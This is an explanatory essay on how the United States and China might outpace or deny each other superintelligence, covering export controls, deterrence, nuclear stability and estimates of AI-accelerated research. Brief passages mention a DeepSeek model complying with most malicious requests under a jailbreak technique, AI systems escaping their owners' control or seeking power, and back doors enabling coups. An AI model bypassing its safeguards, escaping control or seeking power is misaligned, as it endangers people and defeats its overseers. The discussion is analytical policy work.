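# Containment or winning the race: how states might manage a rival's access to superintelligence

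## What is the choice between denying a rival superintelligence and outpacing it?

Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A great power that fears a rival will build it can protect itself in two broad ways. It can try to outpace the rival by getting there first and staying ahead. Or it can pursue denial, which means trying to keep the rival below some level of capability, however advanced its own AI becomes. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. Talk of an "AI race" between them tends to blur the two strategies, partly because a government can pursue both at once with the same tools. But a policy can succeed at one and fail at the other.

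### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly stricter standard, the performance of the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs.

Definitions of AGI vary. The research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and the editors let each contributor choose a definition. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, counts AI as AGI only if it can improve itself without help, and doesn't expect it before the 2030s. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, forecast that AI would be capable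 of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. A few writers think AGI is already here. The disagreement matters little to a state that only wants to be ahead, but it causes real difficulty for a state that wants to keep a rival below a particular level, because that state has to specify the level.

Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes up often in this debate because chips are physical objects, so a government can block their shipment. Anthropic, a leading American AI company and therefore not a neutral party, argues that a shortage of compute is what limits Chinese developers' ability to keep up.

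An intelligence explosion is fast, self-reinforcing progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. A capable system writes better training software, or helps to design better chips and make more of them, and each successor does these jobs better. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible in the work that coding agents now do for AI developers. Sceptics reply that putting even brilliant ideas into practice requires procurement and production, which take time.

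A lead would matter more if technological progress sped up. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think it likely that continued scaling would bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, so a gap that looks trivial today might be significant.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. How much superiority that takes depends on the state of the world. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed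 to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would give anyone such an advantage over a nuclear-armed state, since no lead in AI would make it safe to invade one. If Fearon is right, there is less reason to take drastic measures, whether to deny a rival superintelligence or to outpace it.

An expected advantage can cause conflict before any state has it. International relations scholars speak of a power shift when the balance of power is about to change and the side that will gain cannot credibly promise not to exploit the change. The other side may then prefer to take preventive action while it still can, using sabotage or attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip factories, power plants, the models themselves and the people who build them.

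### Staying ahead and holding a line

Outpacing is a relative goal. It succeeds as long as a state's own level of AI capability, *A*, exceeds its rival's, *B*, by more than some safe margin *m*. Denial is an absolute goal, which succeeds as long as *B* stays below some line *L*, regardless of *A*.

Either policy can succeed while the other fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outpacing requires the United States to lead China by 30 points in AI capability, and denial requires keeping China below 50. If the United States is at 100 and China at 60, outpacing has worked and denial has failed. If the United States is at 40 and China at 45, outpacing has failed because China is ahead, but denial has worked because China is still below 50. Which result an American government should prefer depends on where the danger comes from. If the danger lies in being the weaker side, the lead matters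 more. But a lead doesn't remove the danger from capabilities that are dangerous even in the hands of the weaker side, such as an AI that could disrupt nuclear command systems some of the time.

A real test gave a similar split. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI testing, UK AISI and CAISI, published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The testers gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a simulated corporate network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. That is a comfortable American lead in the race, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If Washington had drawn its line at a Chinese model that could take over a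 small, weakly defended company network on its own, China would now have crossed it. The simulation had no active defenders, so China would be further from crossing a line drawn at well-guarded networks.

A state's own progress helps it outpace a rival, but it does nothing to deny that rival superintelligence and may make denial harder, because the rival can copy the leader's models. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is true, advances by American companies also bring Chinese companies closer to any fixed capability threshold.

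### One export ban, two goals

The American restrictions on chip sales to China show how a single tool can serve either goal. For years the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, an approach that officials called a "sliding scale". The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that approach on 16 September 2022, in a speech summarised by the legal publisher JD Supra. For the most basic technologies, such as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". This goal was larger but still relative to China's progress. Less than a month later the Biden administration announced new export controls. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, described them as designed to "freeze" China's advanced chip production and supercomputing, which is an absolute goal.

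Whether a chip ban succeeds depends on which of the two goals the government had in mind. Suppose, again with invented dates, that American companies will reach some dangerous capability in 2028 and Chinese companies in 2029, and that a ban pushes the Chinese date back to 2032. The American lead grows from one year to four, so the ban succeeds at outpacing China, but it only postpones the failure of denial unless somebody uses the three extra years to put something more lasting in place.

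The two goals also call for different rules about which chips to ban. A government that wants to stay ahead can let a rival buy older chips once it has better ones itself, raising the threshold for a ban as the technology improves. But if it wants to keep the rival below a fixed level of capability, it can't lift a ban just because a chip is outdated. It may even have to tighten the rules over time, because better training methods get more capability out of the same hardware.

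### Five strategies

Outpacing and denial can each take several forms, and a state might also give up on stopping its rival and prepare to live with the result. Five strategies cover most of what people have proposed.

| Strategy | Aim | Main means | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpacing | Keep one's own AI ahead of the rival's by a safe margin | Investment, compute, talent, secrecy, export controls | The rival closes the gap or passes |
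| One-sided denial | Keep the rival below a set level, with no limit on oneself | Export controls, defences against theft and distillation, in the extreme case preventive action | The rival crosses the line, even if it is still far behind |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Make every state hold back from a bid for AI dominance | Credible threats to disable any such project | A state makes the bid anyway, or sabotage leads to war |
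| Mutual containment | Keep both rivals below an agreed level | A treaty or understanding, with verification | Either side crosses the line, openly or in secret |
| Riding out a rival's success | Stay safe and independent although the rival has superintelligence | Survivable nuclear forces, stronger cyber and biological defences | The rival can disarm, coerce or subvert the state |

The best-known version of deterrence by sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so each would hesitate to make one. MAIM attempts to set an absolute limit without a treaty. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that it is hotly contested whether a country could disable another's AI by force without starting a full-scale war.

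Under mutual containment, unlike one-sided denial, a state that wants to limit its rival must accept the same limit itself, and each side needs a way to verify that the other is keeping to it. But the shared limit gives the rival a reason to comply, which one-sided denial doesn't.

A state can easily combine outpacing with one-sided denial, and American policy since 2022 has had elements of both. Preparing to withstand a rival's success is compatible with every other strategy in the table, and it is the only one of the five that is still useful once the rival has succeeded. Outpacing is harder to reconcile with mutual containment, because states that promise not to build superintelligence cannot also race to build it, though they can still compete below an agreed limit.

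### What "containment" means

The word "containment" causes much confusion. The American diplomat George Kennan made it famous as a policy of checking Soviet expansion, for decades if necessary, without going to war. His policy concerned territory and influence, and did not depend on keeping nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, which tested its first one in 1949.

In arguments about AI, "containment" often means denying a rival a technology. This is harder to achieve than Kennan's aim, because a rival that stays peacefully within its borders can still break through by training a more capable model. "Denial" is the clearer term, and "mutual containment" is best kept for an arrangement in which both sides stay below a limit.

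Computer scientists use "containment" in a different sense, to mean keeping an AI system under human control, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. This matters to the rivalry because Rendall and colleagues count loss of control among the three great dangers of a race, along with being overtaken and setting off a war. But it is a separate problem from managing a rival, since a country could keep perfect control of its own AI and be no safer from a rival that had done the same.

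### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence, an idea from military strategy that runs through the debate, means discouraging an act before it happens. Deterrence by punishment relies on a threat to make the actor suffer, as when a state promises to answer a nuclear strike in kind. It requires knowing whom to punish, but Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that the culprit behind a cyberattack or an act of sabotage may stay hidden.

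Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A state can conceal its data centres, harden them and prepare to recover quickly from an attack. Mueller adds that the attacker must also stand to lose something by trying, because otherwise even an attack with poor odds may be worth attempting, and some attacks on AI projects would involve little loss. Deterrence by denial differs from denying a rival a technology, and can work against it. A state that hardens its data centres against sabotage is defending its own AI programme from another state's policy of denial.

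The other idea is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If the United States builds a giant computing centre for fear of falling behind, Chinese leaders can see it as a bid for dominance, and American leaders can see a Chinese centre the same way. AI may make the dilemma worse because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and the two sides may well disagree about who is ahead.

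### The main actors in December 2026

The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts them with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are among the best known. Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. The governments' aims are less clear than the companies'. President Trump favors outpacing in his rhetoric, insisting that America leads and will stay ahead, but American export controls are also partly a form of denial. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Mueller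 thinks Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. But China has as much reason to fear an American superintelligence as America has to fear a Chinese one, and it too could try to deny its rival the technology. Taiwan matters to both countries because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status was already a possible cause of war between them.

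## What is the case for building superintelligence first?

The case for building superintelligence before a rival does rests on five claims: AI can speed up AI research; this makes even a small lead grow; a large lead gives its holder military and economic dominance; the rival is also trying to get there first; and, since someone will succeed, it should be a democracy. People who accept all five tend to see slowing down as reckless, because the loser might never get a second chance.

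A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the doubts add up. Someone who thinks each claim has an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at only 33%. Advocates could fairly answer that a one-in-three chance of a race this decisive is reason enough to hurry.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think that the first to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Once AI does most AI research, they expect the leader to pull further ahead until it can disable any opponent's defences with little loss. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think that people will lose control of the result. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect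 AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance between states. Believers in the dominance doctrine must therefore be confident both that AI will progress quickly and that people can control it.

Building superintelligence first would also end in denying it to rivals, which talk of a race tends to obscure. The winner could use its advantage to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. Milder advocates hope that a coalition of democracies would use its lead to press other countries into a non-proliferation agreement. Either way, the winner would outpace its rivals for a few years in order to keep their AI below a certain level of capability afterwards.

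### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known early version of this case in June 2024, in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI to automate AI research and produce superintelligence about a year after AGI arrived. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compared the resulting military advantage to that of nuclear weapons and warned that authoritarian states could use it for world conquest. Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he has a financial stake in the build-out he recommended.

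In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made racing to AGI the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. This is a different race from the one Aschenbrenner describes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that several of the administration's officials and advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. Selling chips to China can count as winning under that definition, whereas under Aschenbrenner's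 it would help a rival towards a decisive weapon.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is more guarded than Aschenbrenner's essay. It compares two futures. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and curbs distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In the other, Washington does neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic expects a continuing contest over who shapes the rules for AI rather than a race with a finish line. Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

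President Trump made the case briefly in September 2026, when reporters in Ireland asked him about slowing AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown the day before. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and added that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismiss AI companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

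### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the first claim comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks in which a small team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. METR estimates that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that METR tentatively credits about 80% of it to AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

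These numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an underlying benchmark result of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The tasks mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Outsiders also can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

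A doubling is still far from an intelligence explosion. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, explains why the speed-up might stall. AI writes code much faster than people do, but any work that can't go faster will limit the pace of research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would remain. In general, if AI takes over a share *f* of the old work, research can speed up by at most 1/(1 − *f*), so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work. That may happen, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

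### The arithmetic of a lead

If research now runs at *s* times its old pace, America's average lead of seven months equals 7 × *s* months of progress at the old pace. In the table below, the speed-ups of 1.4 and 2 are METR's estimates for Anthropic, applied loosely to American companies in general. The speed-ups of 5 and 10 are illustrative. The last column applies the bottleneck formula.

| Speed of research (old pace = 1) | Worth of a seven-month lead, in months of old progress | Least share of the old work AI must take over |
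|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | None |
| 1.4 | 10 | 29% |
| 2 | 14 | 50% |
| 5 | 35 | 80% |
| 10 | 70 | 90% |

At METR's central estimate, a seven-month gap equals a little over a year of progress at the old pace. If progress were ten times as fast as it used to be, the same gap would equal nearly six years, which is the kind of lead advocates of racing have in mind.

But the second claim, that a small lead grows, is true of the lead in capability and doubtful of the lead in time. Suppose that each country's pace depends only on how good its own AI is. China would then reach every milestone seven months after the United States, however fast both were going. As progress sped up, the gap in capability would widen, while the gap in time would stay the same. The outcome for the United States would depend on whether it could do something irreversible with its advantage within those seven months.

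The lead will also grow in calendar time only if the follower lacks something besides good AI, and Anthropic argues that this is compute. Developers with more chips can run more experiments, find more improvements in their methods, and so get more out of each chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American research runs at five times its old pace, while China, once it has equally good AI, moves at only half the American pace for lack of chips. Progress that takes the United States 12 months would take China 24, and a seven-month lag would grow to 19 months by the end. On this account, the race depends on chip controls, and without them the lead might never grow beyond its initial size.

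But espionage could shrink the American lead. Aschenbrenner thought that American laboratories were doing almost nothing to keep their secrets from Beijing. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his prediction that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. If Chinese agents could steal each new American model a month after it was completed, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. If progress were ten times faster than before, that lead would equal 10 months of progress at the old pace instead of 70. China would still need enough chips to run the stolen models.

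Aschenbrenner's period ended in June 2026. Anthropic now says China is close behind mainly because of distillation and American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use in foreign data centres, none of which requires a spy inside an American laboratory. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to respond to the danger with much tighter security, but Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that it has instead pursued commercial deals and loosened export controls. Anthropic argues that the leaks can be stopped, and that stopping them could secure the 12-to-24-month lead in its better scenario. If AI progressed at twice its old pace, that lead would equal two to four years of progress at the old pace.

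### Would a large lead bring dominance?

Advocates expect a lead in AI to produce leads in other fields. Anthropic argues that advanced models will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and that a new military capability such as better drone coordination could be deployed within weeks. Its best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to find and exploit those bugs.

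The Firefox case is persuasive because it concerns one specific capability. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that most talk of a lead is much vaguer. He asks which capability the leader is ahead in, by how much, and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. If China could launch cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from, that would be a serious advantage regardless of benchmark rankings. A benchmark lead that lasted only until the next release would change very little. Turning a better model into drones would also require finding the minerals, building the factories and training the units.

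Anthropic partly agrees, and treats domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts in the competition. But that concession weakens the case for dominance, because a state could build superintelligence first and still lose ground in adoption or distribution to a rival that built it second.

The more serious objection concerns nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state with superintelligence could escape a rival's nuclear deterrent only by destroying all the rival's weapons in a surprise attack or by building a nearly perfect defence.

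A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time, using thousands of parts that nobody could test together beforehand. Suppose the defender has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. The defender can also make the attack harder with decoys and deception. Fearon credits Andrew Lim with the suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, ballistic missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

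Cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons look more promising for the attacker. Fearon responds that states can cut those systems off from outside networks more rigorously, and that damage to communications would probably be temporary. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb that arrives by another route. A threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them by underwater drone. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The threatened state wouldn't need AGI for any of these countermeasures.

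Economic dominance wouldn't guarantee the ability to coerce a nuclear-armed rival either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker.

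Advocates have two good replies. The first is that a state facing almost six years' worth of new weapons research in seven months might not have time to put countermeasures in place. Fearon accepts that delays could matter, especially in conventional war. But the attacker also has to manufacture its new weapons and learn to use them, and factories may not speed up as much as research does. The second reply is that a state can do a lot of harm without disarming its rival. Fearon allows that AI might help a state seize territory that its rival doesn't regard as vital. He also thinks that if one side could disable the other's military networks while protecting its own, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Taiwan is the obvious concern, and he mentions that China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack.

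The remaining benefit of building superintelligence first is much smaller than proponents of the dominance doctrine claim. A large lead in AI could plausibly decide a regional war or a cyber campaign. It probably could not make a well-prepared nuclear power surrender, unless superintelligence included something like mind control, which Fearon admits would defeat his argument.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

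American companies have long made this case. *Transformer* repeats a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Beijing's published plans suggest other priorities. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which sounds less ambitious. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Perhaps more telling, the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led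 attempt at AGI would require.

Chinese developers also have less money. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models are the way to AGI, and think that an AI would need a physical body. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption.

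There is evidence on the other side. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has spent on AI and chips, and to Chinese military writers who see AI as the means to overtake the American armed forces. Low spending is also weak evidence about intentions, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

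China's government seems to want to lead in useful AI, and some Chinese companies want AGI, but the country as a whole doesn't seem to be racing to build superintelligence. Advocates of building it first can reply that Beijing might change its mind, and Aschenbrenner expected China to become competitive once the Party "wakes up to AGI". They can also argue that intentions hardly matter if Chinese companies stay seven months behind, since China would then reach superintelligence soon after the United States without having planned to. That is a fair point, but it supports guarding a lead more than going as fast as possible, because a follower that keeps up mainly by copying will tend to slow down when the leader does.

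### Why advocates want a democracy to win

The fifth claim, that superintelligence could strengthen authoritarian rule, persuades many people who dislike the idea of a race. Authoritarian governments have always depended on large numbers of police, censors and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit on repression by doing their work, and cites mass surveillance in Xinjiang as an early example. Aschenbrenner feared that a government with superintelligence could make its control total.

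Some also argue that a lead would make development safer. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", Aschenbrenner wrote, because a country that is well ahead can stop to test a dangerous system, while one in a close race may not dare to. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, and it says that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. These figures support the case for an American lead, but a lead improves safety only if the country ahead uses some of it to take precautions.

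The case for building superintelligence first is weakest in assuming that a democracy would remain democratic after winning the race. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides every other authority in the state. An engineer could arrange this in advance by hiding a back door in the system. Fearon argues that if AI really could do almost anything, as some believe, racing to get it first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it. The more decisive the advantage from superintelligence, the less an American victory would ensure that the United States stayed democratic.

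## Why might building it first not be enough?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in May 2025 that if the United States built superintelligence first and kept it under control, China could still build its own some months later. While working on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, he had kept asking what would happen after an American victory, and he came to think that the competition has no definite end. In his view, a good outcome for the United States might also require that China never reach certain levels of AI capability, and that the United States be able to confirm that China has stopped trying.

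### Capabilities that are dangerous at any margin

Adler's example is an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese system has a 2% chance of disabling American nuclear command, and an American system has a 60% chance of disabling China's. If American engineers raise their system's chance to 90%, the American lead grows by about half, but the Chinese system still has a 2% chance of disabling American nuclear command.

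In peacetime that would be a poor gamble for China, since the attack would fail 98 times out of 100 and leave the United States able to retaliate. It would look better in a crisis if Chinese leaders thought an American attack was coming anyway, and they would have more reason to think so at 90% than at 60%. They might also let computers decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. American progress could therefore make China more likely to attack even if its chance of success stayed at 2%. China would have at least as much reason to want to keep superintelligence from the United States as the United States would to keep it from China, which is why Adler describes the interest in denial as mutual.

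This argument fails if the leader can use its lead to protect itself. If better American AI also found and fixed the weaknesses in American command systems, the 2% might fall to 0.1%. The line *L* that a state can't let its rival cross depends partly on the state's own defences. A leader whose defences improve faster than its rival's weapons may therefore never need to hold the rival below a fixed level. This seems most realistic in software, where the side with the best bug-finding AI can repair its own programs before the other side has anything comparable. It seems less realistic in biology, where some analysts fear that AI would help attackers invent new weapons faster than defenders could respond.

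The argument that building superintelligence first is not enough also fails if the leader can use its lead to stop rivals from building it, as advocates of racing hope. Adler accepts that this could happen, but thinks it might take a dominant lead, which the United States may not get even if it is on course to finish first. A seven-month lead, for example, could be enough to finish first but too short to stop rivals from catching up.

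A dominant leader would still need to know that its rival had stopped. A rival that carried on in secret might eventually overtake the leader, or lose control of its own AI in the rush to catch up. Adler complained that researchers had barely studied ways for one country to confirm that another isn't building AGI. Such methods would be just as useful before a race as after one, since two countries that could check on each other might agree not to race.

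### Would a superintelligence settle the matter?

One critic replied to Adler that it would hardly matter which country built a true superintelligence, because it wouldn't stay within borders and no government would remain in charge. People would have no more chance of defending themselves against it than the best human chess players have against the best programs. The critic also argued that a ban on further development wouldn't last in a world that already had powerful AI, and that the only safe outcome is a superintelligence whose values people could live with even if it controlled the whole Earth.

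In reply, Adler didn't dispute that mutual containment would eventually have to include every country. He wanted people who intend to race to recognise how hard it would be to end the competition, and not to count something as a win when it isn't one. He also wanted them to notice that what they would need to win, such as a way to check on the loser, would support cooperation too.

The critic may well be right about the most extreme systems. In that case the race would end, but no state would win it. But an AI that could disable nuclear command 2% of the time would be far less capable than those systems and could arrive well before them. Adler's argument applies to the period when governments are still in charge and AI is already dangerous enough for one country to fear another's.

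### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Adler argues that the winner would still have to deal with the rival's AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that trying to win may be worse than not trying. They grant the premises of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should fear a race.

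Building superintelligence first could be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly and the resulting system could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI improved military power only gradually, rivals would have time to build their own systems or to interfere.

If Chinese leaders believe this too, an American project threatens their country's survival. A limited attack on American data centres or chip factories, perhaps a cyberattack, might seem less dangerous to them than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways the United States might avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to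 win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. The United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal its models, but China has a stronger motive to attack if they can't. Concentrating the work at one well-guarded site would make theft harder but give an attacker a single target.

The claim about war is the least certain part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, China has less to fear, but the United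 States also has less to gain, so his doubts don't justify racing. Leaders also act on what they believe, and the more successfully American advocates persuade Washington that superintelligence would be decisive, the more likely Beijing is to believe it too.

War could also start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues describe a confrontation in which one side has secretly compromised the other's networks, and both go to war expecting to win. An AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan.

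Katzke and Futerman give no probability of their own for loss of control, but they argue that the danger is worse if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the sudden jump in capability that made it decisive would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would shift money and researchers from safety to capability, and its secrecy would make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety.

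A race also brings more projects to the point where a mistake could be catastrophic. Rendall and colleagues refer to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of several actors to decide the outcome for all of them. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. With ten independent projects, the chance of disaster rises from 5% to about 40%. Keeping some of them below the dangerous level would therefore reduce the risk even if nobody cared about the balance of power.

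The simplest danger of a race is being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win, and that it might not be the United States. If China isn't racing yet, American talk of a race may push it to start. China could then pool its companies' computing power and fund a single project with state money.

### How much trust would it take to hold back?

Advocates of racing can accept all these dangers and still say that the United States has no choice, because China would go ahead anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. The leaders regard the two outcomes as equally disastrous. If they put national survival first, they will build it, because 10% is the smaller risk. But if an agreement that Washington could verify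 reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the same reasoning would lead them not to build it.

They conclude that this is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and race if the other races. In their illustration, both sides get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. A state that puts the probability of its rival holding back at *p* can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above about 11%, so holding back requires very little trust.

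That result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If leaders thought it was worth 9 points rather than 2, they would need to be more than 50% confident in their rival. At 12 points no amount of trust would be enough, because racing would be better whatever the rival did, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect to win safely will choose a higher number than people who expect war or loss of control, and the paper's model can clarify their disagreement but not settle it.

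### What a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner claimed that a lead makes development safer, and proposed that America "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right during an intelligence explosion, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues think the plan to build superintelligence first would be hard to carry out. It assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States finished, and that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. It also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the aims its makers intended.

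Even a government that wanted to pause could do so only until its lead ran out. If the United States were seven months ahead of China, a seven-month pause would use up that lead, and any further pause would put it behind.

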